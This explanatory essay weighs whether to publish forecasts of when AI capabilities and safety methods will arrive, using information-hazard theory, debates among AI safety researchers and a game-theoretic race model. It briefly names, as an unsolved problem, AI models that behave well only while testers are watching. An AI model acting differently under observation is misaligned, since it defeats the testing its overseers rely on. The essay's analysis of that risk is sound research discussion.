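# Whether to publish estimates of when AI capabilities and AI safety will advance

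## What timing estimates say and how true information can do harm

Some forecasters try to predict when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do particular things, such as write software without human engineers or run AI research on their own. Fewer people try to predict when researchers will know how to make such systems safe. Governments, companies and other researchers can use these forecasts to prepare. But a forecast may also help or encourage developers to build a dangerous system sooner, and some researchers have kept their estimates private for that reason.

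Daniel Kokotajlo's work shows how the question comes up. In 2021 he published a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", which set out his expectations for AI over the next five years and promised a sequel on 2027 and beyond. OpenAI hired him a year later. His job there limited what he could say in public, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) recounts, and the sequel did not appear. He left in 2024 and founded a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. It published the sequel in April 2025 as *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far surpasses human ability by early 2028. Even a researcher with no employer to answer to would have had to choose in those years between publishing a date, publishing a date with the reasons for it, and saying nothing. Publishing would have given everyone more warning, but every competing developer would also have learned that a well-informed person thought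 the goal was close, and perhaps why.

### Two dates and the gap between them

A timing estimate is a stated date, range or probability distribution for when an AI capability or a safety method will exist. A capability date is when a dangerous capability arrives, and a safety date is when the methods that make it safe are ready. The two dates must refer to the same capability, because a method that works on a coding assistant may fail on a system that directs its own research.

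Suppose, with invented dates, that a capability will arrive in 2032 and the methods that make it safe in 2035. For three years, people could build the system without being able to make it safe. If both dates came four years earlier, in 2028 and 2031, the world would have less time to prepare, but the dangerous period would still last three years. If only the safety date moved to 2031, there would be no dangerous period, even though the capability still arrived in 2032. Differential progress means how fast safety advances relative to dangerous capability, and it determines which date comes first.

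A disclosure can move either date. Its acceleration is how much earlier the capability date comes than it would without the disclosure. The table continues the invented example.

| Effect of publishing | Capability date | Safety date | Years of capability without safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts | 2032 | 2035 | 3 |
| Only developers speed up | 2031 | 2035 | 4 |
| Both speed up, safety researchers more | 2031 | 2033 | 2 |
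| Safety researchers speed up a great deal | 2031 | 2030 | 0 |

The acceleration is one year in every row except the first, but the dangerous period grows in one case and shrinks in two. If *G* is the safety date minus the capability date, and publishing brings the capability date forward by *a* and the safety date forward by *s*, the new gap is *G* + *a* − *s*, so publishing narrows the gap only when *s* is larger than *a*. The gap is not the only thing that matters, because an earlier capability date leaves lawmakers less time whatever safety researchers achieve, and a developer may decline to use a safety method that exists.

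Careful forecasters give distributions instead of single years, and the important quantity is then the probability that safety comes first. Even when the median date for safety is earlier, the capability can have a substantial chance of arriving first. Suppose the capability is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2040, and the safety method in 2029, 2031 or 2035, each independently of the other. The median safety date is a year before the median capability date, but the capability comes first in four of the nine possible pairs, a 44% chance.

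### Capability dates that people have published

The AI Futures Project publishes unusually detailed estimates of when AI capabilities will arrive, and it revises them publicly. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

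Much of the change came from one measurement. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kokotajlo had thought that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, but he revised this to 4 months after seeing newer data. He had also expected an automated coder to need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, but he now thought one-year tasks were enough because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This one-year threshold is a personal judgement, so readers can't check it against public data as they can the doubling time.

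The AI Futures Project published its next update in August 2026, with slightly shorter forecasts. The group saw a weakness in using time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, so it added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at those companies. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, guessed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and expected an automated coder at an uplift of about 20. In a simple version of the calculation, the amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. A doubling time of 3.6 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, gives late 2027.

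These forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out laws, pauses and any other deliberate slowdown, so they are not quite predictions of what will happen. They also cover a wide range of dates. In August, Brendan Halstead gave his own forecast for the first time, putting the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He had lowered the model's figures because he thought they were too confident.

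Giving a single year hides how wide that range is. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines Kokotajlo's distribution for a stronger milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of science. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He worries that most people treat a named year as a deadline and will dismiss the forecaster when it passes.

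OpenAI's best-known date is a target. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said in an October 2025 livestream that OpenAI expected AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced AI researcher by March 2028, as The Information reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the 2028 date an internal goal that the company might completely fail to meet, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), citing The Guardian. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company had reached the intern goal by its own measurements and was making strong progress towards March 2028. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A target like this is informative because the company directs money and staff towards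 it, but it also helps with recruitment and investment, and it isn't necessarily the date OpenAI thinks most likely.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam doubts short AI timelines in general. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google on real work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. By his account, the length of real task that AI could finish at OpenAI, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short period, but the data cover the kind of work that the forecasts are about, which is a reason not to ignore the later dates in each forecaster's distribution.

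### Safety dates, which are rarer

Far fewer people have put a date on safety. Capability forecasters can extend a measured trend, but safety has no comparable trend and no agreed end point. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI set itself the goal of solving the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment within four years, which meant by July 2027. Superintelligence alignment means getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. OpenAI added that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the effort. It would count the problem as solved only once the evidence had convinced machine learning and safety researchers, and it is hard to forecast when a research community will be convinced.

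OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after it was formed. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, and OpenAI reassigned its staff of about 25. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to the promised share, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. One of them said nobody had ever settled how to count the 20%. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times struggled for computing power. The four-year goal assumed resources that, on these accounts, the team never received. An estimated date for safety progress always depends on such resources, and it is more easily upset than a date for capabilities, because capability work has commercial funding.

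By September 2026 OpenAI was writing that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and that it could not assume safety would keep pace. It gave a date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher but no matching date for safety. It argued that such a researcher could also do safety research. If so, building one earlier would also bring safety advances sooner, though perhaps not soon enough.

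In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave dates for advances in both safety and capabilities. He would bet strongly that interpretability, the effort to understand what happens inside an AI model, would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035. He compared this to a medical scan. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, which leaves a gap of three to nine years. Anthropic aimed to have interpretability that could reliably detect most model problems by 2027, but this is a target, and it sets a lower bar than the full scan.

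Amodei did not treat the safety date as all or nothing, since each advance in interpretability finds some further problems and interpretability is only one of several safety methods. Still, he used the gap between the safety and capability dates to argue for more researchers, for rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and for export controls on chips, which he thought could win a lead of a year or two to use for interpretability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* later used the same gap to argue for government action. It took the safety date from Amodei and the capability date from Kokotajlo and his co-authors. Because the two forecasts rest on different assumptions, the gap between them deserves less trust than one from a single forecaster.

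### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied the usual vocabulary for the harm that a published estimate might do. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes harm from false information.

Bostrom's concept covers only harm from true information, and readers cannot yet check whether a statement about 2030 is true. A timing estimate still conveys true information about the evidence behind it and about what a competent person who has seen that evidence believes. A badly mistaken estimate can also set off a rush, but that harm falls outside Bostrom's concept.

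Three of Bostrom's types of information hazard matter here. A **data hazard** comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which is Bostrom's example. A date alone contains almost no such detail, but the evidence for it may. In late 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. To make the estimate, METR studied test scores of unreleased models, gains in training efficiency and the company's use of computing power. Anthropic had the right to redact anything, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). This left the public with the conclusion but without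 most of the means to check it. Such redactions protect trade secrets as well as safety, and outsiders cannot easily tell which purpose a given one serves.

An **idea hazard** is a general idea that can do harm when it spreads, even without details. Bostrom observes that the general idea of using fission to make a bomb might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and that merely demonstrating that something is possible can lead others to work on it. From a capability date, competitors can learn that someone who has looked into the matter thinks the system can be built, and within a few years. This is much weaker evidence than a demonstration because the forecaster may be wrong, and it adds little where competitors already believe the same thing. A safety date can also be an idea hazard if it leads a developer to think that the safety problem will soon be solved and that there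 is no need to wait.

An **attention hazard** is the harm that can come from drawing attention to information that is already public. The AI Futures Project's April forecast relied on METR's published measurements, which any developer could have extrapolated, but a striking scenario reaches people who would never have extrapolated them. According to HotNews.ro, US vice-president JD Vance referred to *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI arms race with China. Such attention might make a government more cautious or more hasty, and we can't tell which from the mention alone.

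Withholding an estimate can also be hazardous. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. By "hazard" he means a risk, so calling an estimate hazardous does not settle whether to publish it. He says he has not tried to work out how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. Amodei's essay carried an attention hazard because he told readers that enormously powerful AI might be a year or two away. He also told them that a method for checking such systems might be years behind, and asked them to work on it.

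## Identifying which parts of an estimate could speed up dangerous work

A published estimate usually contains more than a date. Kokotajlo's forecasts came with a growth trend, a judgement about how good an AI must be to replace engineers, and his impression of one model. Only some of this would help someone trying to build a dangerous system sooner, so a researcher can withhold those parts and publish the rest.

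An estimate can have up to six parts. The bare date is the year or probability distribution alone. Outside-view reasoning is forecasting from base rates and trends, such as the growth of METR's time horizons. Inside-view reasoning is forecasting from a specific account of how developers will build the system. A forecaster may also list missing pieces, the abilities current systems lack, and may rely on private data about systems the public has not seen. An estimate with a safety date may name safety bottlenecks, the unsolved problems that delay that date.

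A published estimate can speed up dangerous work. A developer might use a technical detail in it as a research lead, investors might put in money because the goal looks close, and a company or government might start racing because it fears a rival will get there first. An estimate can also do harm if people become complacent and put off preparing because the capability looks far away or the safety problem looks nearly solved.

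### Why some researchers have kept estimates private

Jessica Taylor worked from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she recalls that people discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would be developed. They told her that a real conversation about the topic among "rationalists", the community around the online forum LessWrong, would make AI come sooner, which would be more dangerous.

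Many people around Taylor were starting to expect AI soon. At a conference in early 2017, another guest said a "short timelines bug" was going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person across most mental work, was 5 to 15 years away. MIRI's leaders also shortened their estimates, and MIRI became very secretive. It told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, since someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Taylor expected AGI later than her colleagues did. By her account, people tried to convince her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract and without mentioning any new algorithm.

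Taylor later published forecasting work similar to the post she had not written, and she invites readers to "judge for yourself how dangerous this is". Her account is one person's recollection several years later, and it only outlines the other side's argument. MIRI's leaders later wrote that more candid and honest conversation in the wider community would improve humanity's chances.

Taylor's 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam" argued that various pressures were distorting people's forecasts towards early dates. A commenter who worked for MIRI, but was giving a personal view, offered a more specific reason for keeping quiet. If someone thinks AGI is close because technology X and technology Y fit together neatly, announcing this makes it more likely that somebody will combine them and bring AGI sooner. The commenter compared this with early discussion of whether nuclear weapons were possible,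 a technical question on which scientists might have private information, including hunches from their own work. The commenter thought it had been sensible not to discuss that question openly.

At MIRI, Taylor encountered the view that almost any serious public discussion of dates was dangerous. The commenter's argument applies mainly to inside-view reasoning and leaves open whether a researcher could safely publish a date without the reasons for it.

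### The date on its own

In reply to the MIRI commenter, another participant suggested that the forecaster publish the whole probability distribution and say roughly what share of the reasoning was technical and would stay private. The rest, such as base rates, could be public. This participant saw very little downside in telling people which kinds of reasoning had persuaded the forecaster. Two years later, in the discussion under Taylor's memoir, someone else argued that merely stating a date on the forum seemed pretty harmless, and that the problem was adding "because" and describing the path to AGI.

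A date could still attract money or start a race, but this depends heavily on who gives it. The person who called dates harmless made an exception for a high-profile article in which a famous AI researcher or politician claims that a focused project could build AGI today, because it might contribute to a worldwide sprint. A little-known researcher's date would be one of many already published. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within either 23 or 92 years, depending on the question's wording, and the heads of AI companies publish much earlier dates.

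Presentation matters as well, because a median year in a spreadsheet would not have drawn the audience that *AI 2027* did. In the weeks after it came out, the AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people had visited its website and that its members had given talks at Harvard and at OpenAI.

Readers can also try to work out the reasons for an unexplained date. The MIRI commenter gave the example of the Space Shuttle, which the US government justified with obviously implausible savings. As the commenter tells it, the Soviets trusted the Americans to be rational, inferred that the Shuttle must have a secret use, and built a copy to be ready for it. The Shuttle had no such use, but if it had, the Soviets might have found it by asking what the Americans knew that they did not. Similarly, if a researcher spends three years on one obscure method and then publishes a surprisingly early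 date, competitors have some idea where to look. They would learn much less from the same date if it came from a generalist who studies trends.

A late date may make people complacent. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, writes in her first Substack post that people who thought AGI was far away used to dismiss its problems as science fiction or put them in "the later bucket". She thinks this was sensible for anyone who really believed the technology would not arrive within a couple of decades. But if they were wrong, they put off valuable preparation. People can also be complacent without a forecast. A commenter on her post described a room of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI could soon replace them.

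An early date can misdirect safety work too. Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, argues that people trying to prevent human extinction put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years, and too little into plans that would pay off later. A reasonable counterargument is that if AGI comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each extra contribution counts for more. In either case, a date affects safety researchers as well as developers, and it can slow down safety work without speeding up capabilities.

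### Trends and base rates

Outside-view reasoning mostly relies on information that developers already have. The participant who proposed publishing it accepted some risk, because people who understand the AI landscape better might use that understanding for capabilities research. The more obvious danger is that a chart showing that systems improve reliably as developers spend more on them gives people a reason to invest more.

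For this reason it is hard to classify the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger models trained with more data and computing power will keep gaining abilities. It is both a trend that forecasters can extrapolate and a set of instructions for building more capable models. One commenter under Taylor's memoir thought that what people at MIRI feared had in fact happened. On this view, discussion of short timelines had some effect on research into scaling laws, which describe how predictably models improve as they grow. That research had some effect on OpenAI's decision to scale its models aggressively, which sped up progress by "a decent amount". The commenter stressed how close the forum's community was to some of the world's best AI laboratories. Even so, the commenter thought that public discussion had probably been worth it, but added that someone who reached the opposite conclusion would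 not be crazy.

Nobody in the exchange measured any step in this chain. According to Anthropic's own history, several of its future founders developed scaling laws in 2019. This fits the idea that people worried about AI were also advancing it, but it doesn't show that forum discussions led them to do so. If each step was only a partial cause, the discussions' share of the final speed-up could be small even if the whole account is true.

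Another participant asked whether the matter was settled by 2021, since GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, had already shown everyone what scaling could do. The first commenter disagreed, saying that most AI companies still weren't taking the scaling hypothesis seriously, so a persuasive argument could bring in more of them.

However, an article probably could not have persuaded them when GPT-3 had not. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that the GPT-3 paper met with "no fanfare and much scoffing". People thought it absurd and wasteful to train a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on tests. An executive who had seen OpenAI's published method and results and still didn't believe in scaling was unlikely to change course because of one more forum post repeating a familiar argument. The early discussions are more concerning, because they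 may have reached the few people who were ready to act on them.

The editors of a forum once promoted an article arguing that AI was in an "overhang", where existing hardware and budgets would allow far larger models than anyone had trained. Someone asked why they did not consider it an information hazard. One editor answered that the view was already fairly common among machine learning researchers, that a clear summary could help people coordinate, and that the article paid more attention to safety than the next one on the subject probably would. The article had also already spread on a popular technology site. These are good reasons for thinking the extra attention did little harm, but they would not apply to the first person who noticed the overhang.

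Trends can also mislead people into waiting. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that the computing power used in training was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single training run would have cost around a trillion dollars by 2025, so some people concluded that progress would soon stall unless AGI came first. The actual doubling time was probably 6 to 10 months, so growth could continue much longer than they expected.

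### The account of how developers will build the system

An inside-view account contains the kind of statement the MIRI commenter worried about, that AGI is near because X and Y fit together. In the comments on Taylor's memoir, the participant who thought bare dates harmless described two cases where such a statement could be a problem. The writer might point to an obscure line of research, or might add new concrete evidence or good new arguments for a well-known path that most people do not accept. A writer who repeats a familiar claim about a well-known method reveals nothing new.

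A third participant gave an example from music. In about 2014, this person noticed that a song displayed as a chart of its frequencies is basically an image, so existing image software might work on music. This included "style transfer", which redraws one picture in the style of another. The first similar paper the participant knew of came out in 2018. If the participant had published the idea in 2014, someone might have done the work up to four years earlier. But the participant also said that companies with large music libraries had little interest in such research because they wanted to stay on good terms with musicians, that the idea might have been bad, and that perhaps nobody would have taken it up just from reading about it.

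A rough estimate of the acceleration from publishing a research lead is the product of three numbers: the chance that the idea is right, the chance that some developer acts on it because of the publication, and how much later developers would otherwise have found it. With invented figures of 20%, 10%, and four years, the expected acceleration is 0.2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.08 years, or about a month, if the capability cannot arrive without the idea. If the author is so well known that the second chance rises to 50%, the expected acceleration is nearly five months.

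Critics of secrecy mostly argue that the first of these figures is small. A useful lead requires precise knowledge of the path to AGI, and one participant thought it implausible that forecasters had it. They might have it if AGI were very close, but then other people would soon find the same path anyway. This argument works for vague ideas and for ideas that others are about to have, but not for an idea that is precise, correct and five years ahead of everyone else. Such ideas are rare, but they are what the MIRI commenter had in mind.

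The participant who replied to the MIRI commenter also argued that predicting how AI will reach human level is very hard, and that safety researchers have no obvious advantage over other thoughtful machine learning researchers. The more likely they are to be wrong, the less harm they do by publishing. The MIRI commenter agreed. But this doubt also makes the estimate less valuable. A forecaster who says an inside-view account is safe to publish because it is probably wrong can't fairly also claim that the public needs to hear it because it is probably right.

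A forecaster who shares the account with nobody will not find out if people have already tried to combine X and Y and failed. The MIRI commenter accepted this and recommended private discussion, which the other side considered a poor substitute for public criticism.

They also disagreed about precedent. The participant who favoured openness pointed out that people had faced a similar choice two decades earlier over recursive self-improvement. Publishing the idea might have encouraged developers to attempt it, but this participant thought publishing was clearly right. The idea was general and included no method, so it is a better precedent for publishing the broad outline of a path than for publishing X and Y. The decision to publish also looks less clearly right now that OpenAI has made an automated AI researcher one of its goals, although nobody in the exchange could show how much the early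 writing contributed to that goal.

### The list of missing pieces

People who argue that AGI is some way off, as Tsvi does, have to say what current systems lack. The more precisely they describe it, the more useful the description is to a developer.

Describing a needed breakthrough in general terms is harmless. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has publicly named three breakthroughs he thinks AGI needs: continual learning (learning new things after training ends), world models (internal representations of how the world works), and better reasoning and planning. Rival developers know about all three. They would learn more from a forecaster who explained why attempts at continual learning fail and what change would fix them.

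A hazardous missing piece is hard to recognise because it may look unimpressive. One proposal was to call an idea hazardous only if it advances capabilities by more than a typical paper at a leading conference, works on real systems at scale, is not already known in the field, and has no particular value for safety. A critic objected to the requirement that the idea work on real systems at scale, using an analogy. In a world with aeroplanes but no rockets, the first rockets would not work, because they would need parts such as rocket fuel that nobody had invented. Inventing the fuel would be important progress, but it would not make any aeroplane fly faster. The critic therefore thought that the most hazardous AI research might be obscure theoretical work on the brain, by people whose models do nothing impressive.

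The critic thought the danger of sharing such ideas depends on who shares them, so not everyone needs to keep quiet. Someone has probably already proposed the missing piece, but it has not caught on because it sounds implausible or has not been demonstrated. If an unknown person says that X is the answer, few people will listen even if it is true, because unknown people make such claims all the time. More people would listen to someone who gave a keynote at a major conference, controlled research funding, or published working code. Influential forecasters should therefore be more careful with lists of missing pieces than obscure ones. Ranking the pieces by importance can also matter, because a company already working on ten problems may move its staff to the top one.

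The critic also suggested asking whether capabilities researchers would find and publish the idea anyway before anyone built a dangerous system. If so, a safety researcher can often work on something else until they publish it. Waiting does little harm, and none if the idea turns out to be wrong.

### Private data about current systems

Some forecasters have seen evidence from inside a company, as METR did at Anthropic. Disclosing such evidence can do more harm than disclosing a theory, because it describes something that already works. If a forecaster reveals that a company needs only a third of the computing power it needed a year ago, competitors learn that a method for this exists, even if they don't learn what it is. They may also conclude that they are falling behind. Details of the experiments would also give them a research direction to pursue.

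Hinting at private data has many of the same disadvantages. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on a research forum, looked into excitement on Twitter about secret progress at OpenAI. He advised readers alarmed by a widely shared comment of Gwern's to undo at least part of the change they had made to their estimates, and suggested, half in jest, that OpenAI might be running psychological operations. Rumours had evidently changed when people expected AI to advance, though outsiders had no data to examine. Another forum writer complained that people who expected AGI within five years often gave no reason except that they had thought about it a lot, or that employees of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to believe it. A forecaster who cites evidence that others can't see may encourage a race and leave them unable to check whether the alarm is justified.

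### The list of unsolved safety problems

Publishing a list of unsolved safety problems invites people to work on them, which can also speed up capabilities, depending on the problem. For each problem, a forecaster can ask whether a developer who cared nothing about safety would still want the solution. For example, a forecaster might write that AI systems lose track of their instructions during long tasks. Safety researchers want to fix this because a system that ignores its instructions is dangerous, but companies also want it fixed because customers will pay more for a system that can work unsupervised for a week. A method for detecting whether a model behaves well only while testers are watching has less obvious commercial value.

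The broadest argument against publication comes from a forum post that asks people to stop publishing ideas, insights and research about AI altogether. Far more people, with far more money, work on capabilities than on alignment, and the post argues that most ideas about AI are useful to both groups. Even an alignment design is only a few changes away from a design for a dangerous system, and the post's author thinks insights from interpretability would simply help OpenAI move faster. Alignment researchers may also already have more of the ideas they need than capabilities researchers do, in which case publication helps capabilities researchers more.

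The author argues that an idea that is already public can still become more widely known, and that nobody should help one go from 85% known to 87%. Labelling an idea as frightening does not help, in the author's view, because the label still shows people which ideas are powerful. The author also rejects the defence that a contribution is small, since it still pushes in the wrong direction. The author recommends sharing ideas only among trusted alignment researchers, but admits that no system for doing so exists and advises people to keep their ideas to themselves until one does.

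In terms of the earlier example, the author claims that publication almost always brings the capability date forward by more than the safety date. That is possible, but the post contains no evidence on the size of either effect. The claim that alignment researchers need outside ideas less could easily be backwards, since people in a small field have fewer colleagues to learn from. The author also says that alignment needs more years of work done in sequence, but that work will take longer if each researcher has to repeat what others have done in private. Refusing to consider small effects because of their direction does not settle whether to publish, because silence also has effects, and the two can only be compared by size.

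The post encourages people to publish material that helps capabilities researchers realise that their safety plans will fail, so it does not condemn every list of safety problems. A forecaster who explains why a company's plan would not work, without proposing a better way to control the system, would be doing roughly that. Adding a diagnosis and a likely solution makes the list more useful to developers. A short list can also cause complacency, because readers may think the named problems are the only ones left.

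### Sorting an invented estimate

Suppose a little-known researcher drafts an estimate of when an AI will be able to run its own research programme. The table lists the parts of this estimate, all invented, and rates how concerning it would be to publish each one.

| Part | What the researcher writes | Main route to harm | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare dates | Capability in 2031, with an 80% interval from 2028 to 2045; safety methods in 2034 | Investment or a race | Low |
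| Outside view | The tasks that public models can complete are doubling in length every four months | Investment | Low |
| Inside view | Developers will get there by joining a memory method from an obscure paper to a training method from robotics | A research lead | High |
| Missing pieces | Systems cannot keep learning after training, and this matters more than any other gap | Developers move staff to the problem | Uncertain |
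| Private data | A friend at a company has seen an unreleased model work alone for nine days | A race | High |
| Safety bottleneck | Nobody can tell whether a model behaves well only because testers are watching | Complacency, if readers think nothing else is unsolved | Low |
| Safety bottleneck | Models lose track of their instructions during long tasks | A research lead with commercial value | Uncertain |

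The ratings depend on the circumstances. If the researcher were the chief scientist of a leading AI company, the concern about the bare dates would be uncertain, because investors and governments would act on them. If several laboratories had already tried the combination of memory and training methods, the concern about the inside-view account would drop to low. The private data would still be a problem even if the friend's report were false, because a rival might believe the report.

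The researcher could delete the two high-concern parts and publish the rest, but readers might still learn something about what was missing. If the public trend alone pointed to 2035 and the researcher gave 2031, a careful competitor could infer that the withheld evidence had moved the estimate about four years earlier.

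## Predicting how competing developers would react

The harm from such an inference depends on what the competitor does next. A developer that learns a capability is four years closer than expected might drop safety precautions to get there first. It might also carry on as before, or give up because it is too far behind. Researchers have used game theory to work out a developer's best response when its rivals are making the same calculation. Their models are very simple, but they show when better information makes a race more dangerous and when it makes the race safer.

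### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

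A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so a higher μ means capability matters more compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score in the race, which is a large advantage if μ is 0.5 and a small one if μ is 10.

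Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. All of them choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, because the team gets *s* instead of *s*(1 − *e*), so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI would now be less safe if it won, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*). If this value is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

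If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. A strong team can be careful because its rivals are probably weaker, while a weak team takes more risk. The strongest team still wins, so the danger comes from races in which even that team is weak.

If all teams know each other's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To draw level with a leader whose safety is *s*, the second team must lower its safety to *s* − Δ. Its payoff would then be *s* − Δ from winning, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) from letting the leader win. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. That is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it.

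### Two worked cases

The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, first with high enmity and a wide range of capabilities, then with both reduced.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk when *e* = 1, μ = 2 | Risk when *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(2*e*) | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | *x*/(*e* + 1) | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | Δ/*e* | 42% | 67% |

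When *e* = 1 and μ = 2, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level of *s* = 2/2 = 1, and there is no risk. Teams that know only their own capability choose a safety level of half that capability. The stronger of two teams has an average capability of 4/3, so the winner's average safety level is 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The lead is less than 1 in three quarters of races, and the average safety level across all races is 7/12, which gives a risk of 5/12.

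When *e* = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, teams that know nothing choose a safety level of *s* = 0.5. With private knowledge, the stronger team's safety level is its capability divided by 1.5. Its capability averages 1/3, so its safety level averages 2/9 and the risk is 7/9. With public knowledge, the leader's safety level is twice its lead. The lead averages 1/6, so the safety level averages 1/3 and the risk is 2/3.

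Public knowledge is therefore worse than private knowledge in one case and better in the other. Halving the enmity halves the lead a team needs before it can be completely safe, from 1 to 0.5, because a rival that gets half the value of the leader's success has less reason to gamble. With private knowledge, the capability a team needs for complete safety only falls from 2 to 1.5. The range of capabilities, μ, also matters. If *e* stays at 0.5 and μ rises above 5/3, public knowledge becomes riskier again, because a wide range makes it very unlikely that both teams are weak, while close races remain fairly common.

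### What a timing estimate would tell the teams

A team might not know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues explain in a footnote that AI researchers were close to this position in 2013. Organisations knew what resources and knowledge they had, but not how hard AI was or which routes were likely to lead there, so they were "effectively ignorant" of their ability to build it.

A good timing estimate can reduce this kind of ignorance. Developers can learn from a bare date roughly how hard the problem is, and a company that knows its own budget and staff can then judge its chances better. They can learn more from an inside-view account, because they can judge their strength by whether they already have expertise in the method it names. Publishing private data about a named company, such as METR's findings on Anthropic, moves the race towards the case where everyone knows everyone's capability.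 In this model, teams with such information are never safer than teams that know nothing, and they can be less safe.

Developers know much more now than they did in 2013. They can follow METR's time horizons and test each other's released models. Much of the harm that information causes in the model may therefore already have happened.

An estimate could do more harm by leading another well-funded company to believe that AGI is within reach than by revealing to existing rivals how they compare. In the case with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, adding a third team raises the risk from 0% to 33% even if nobody learns anything about capabilities, and from 42% to 53% if capabilities are public knowledge.

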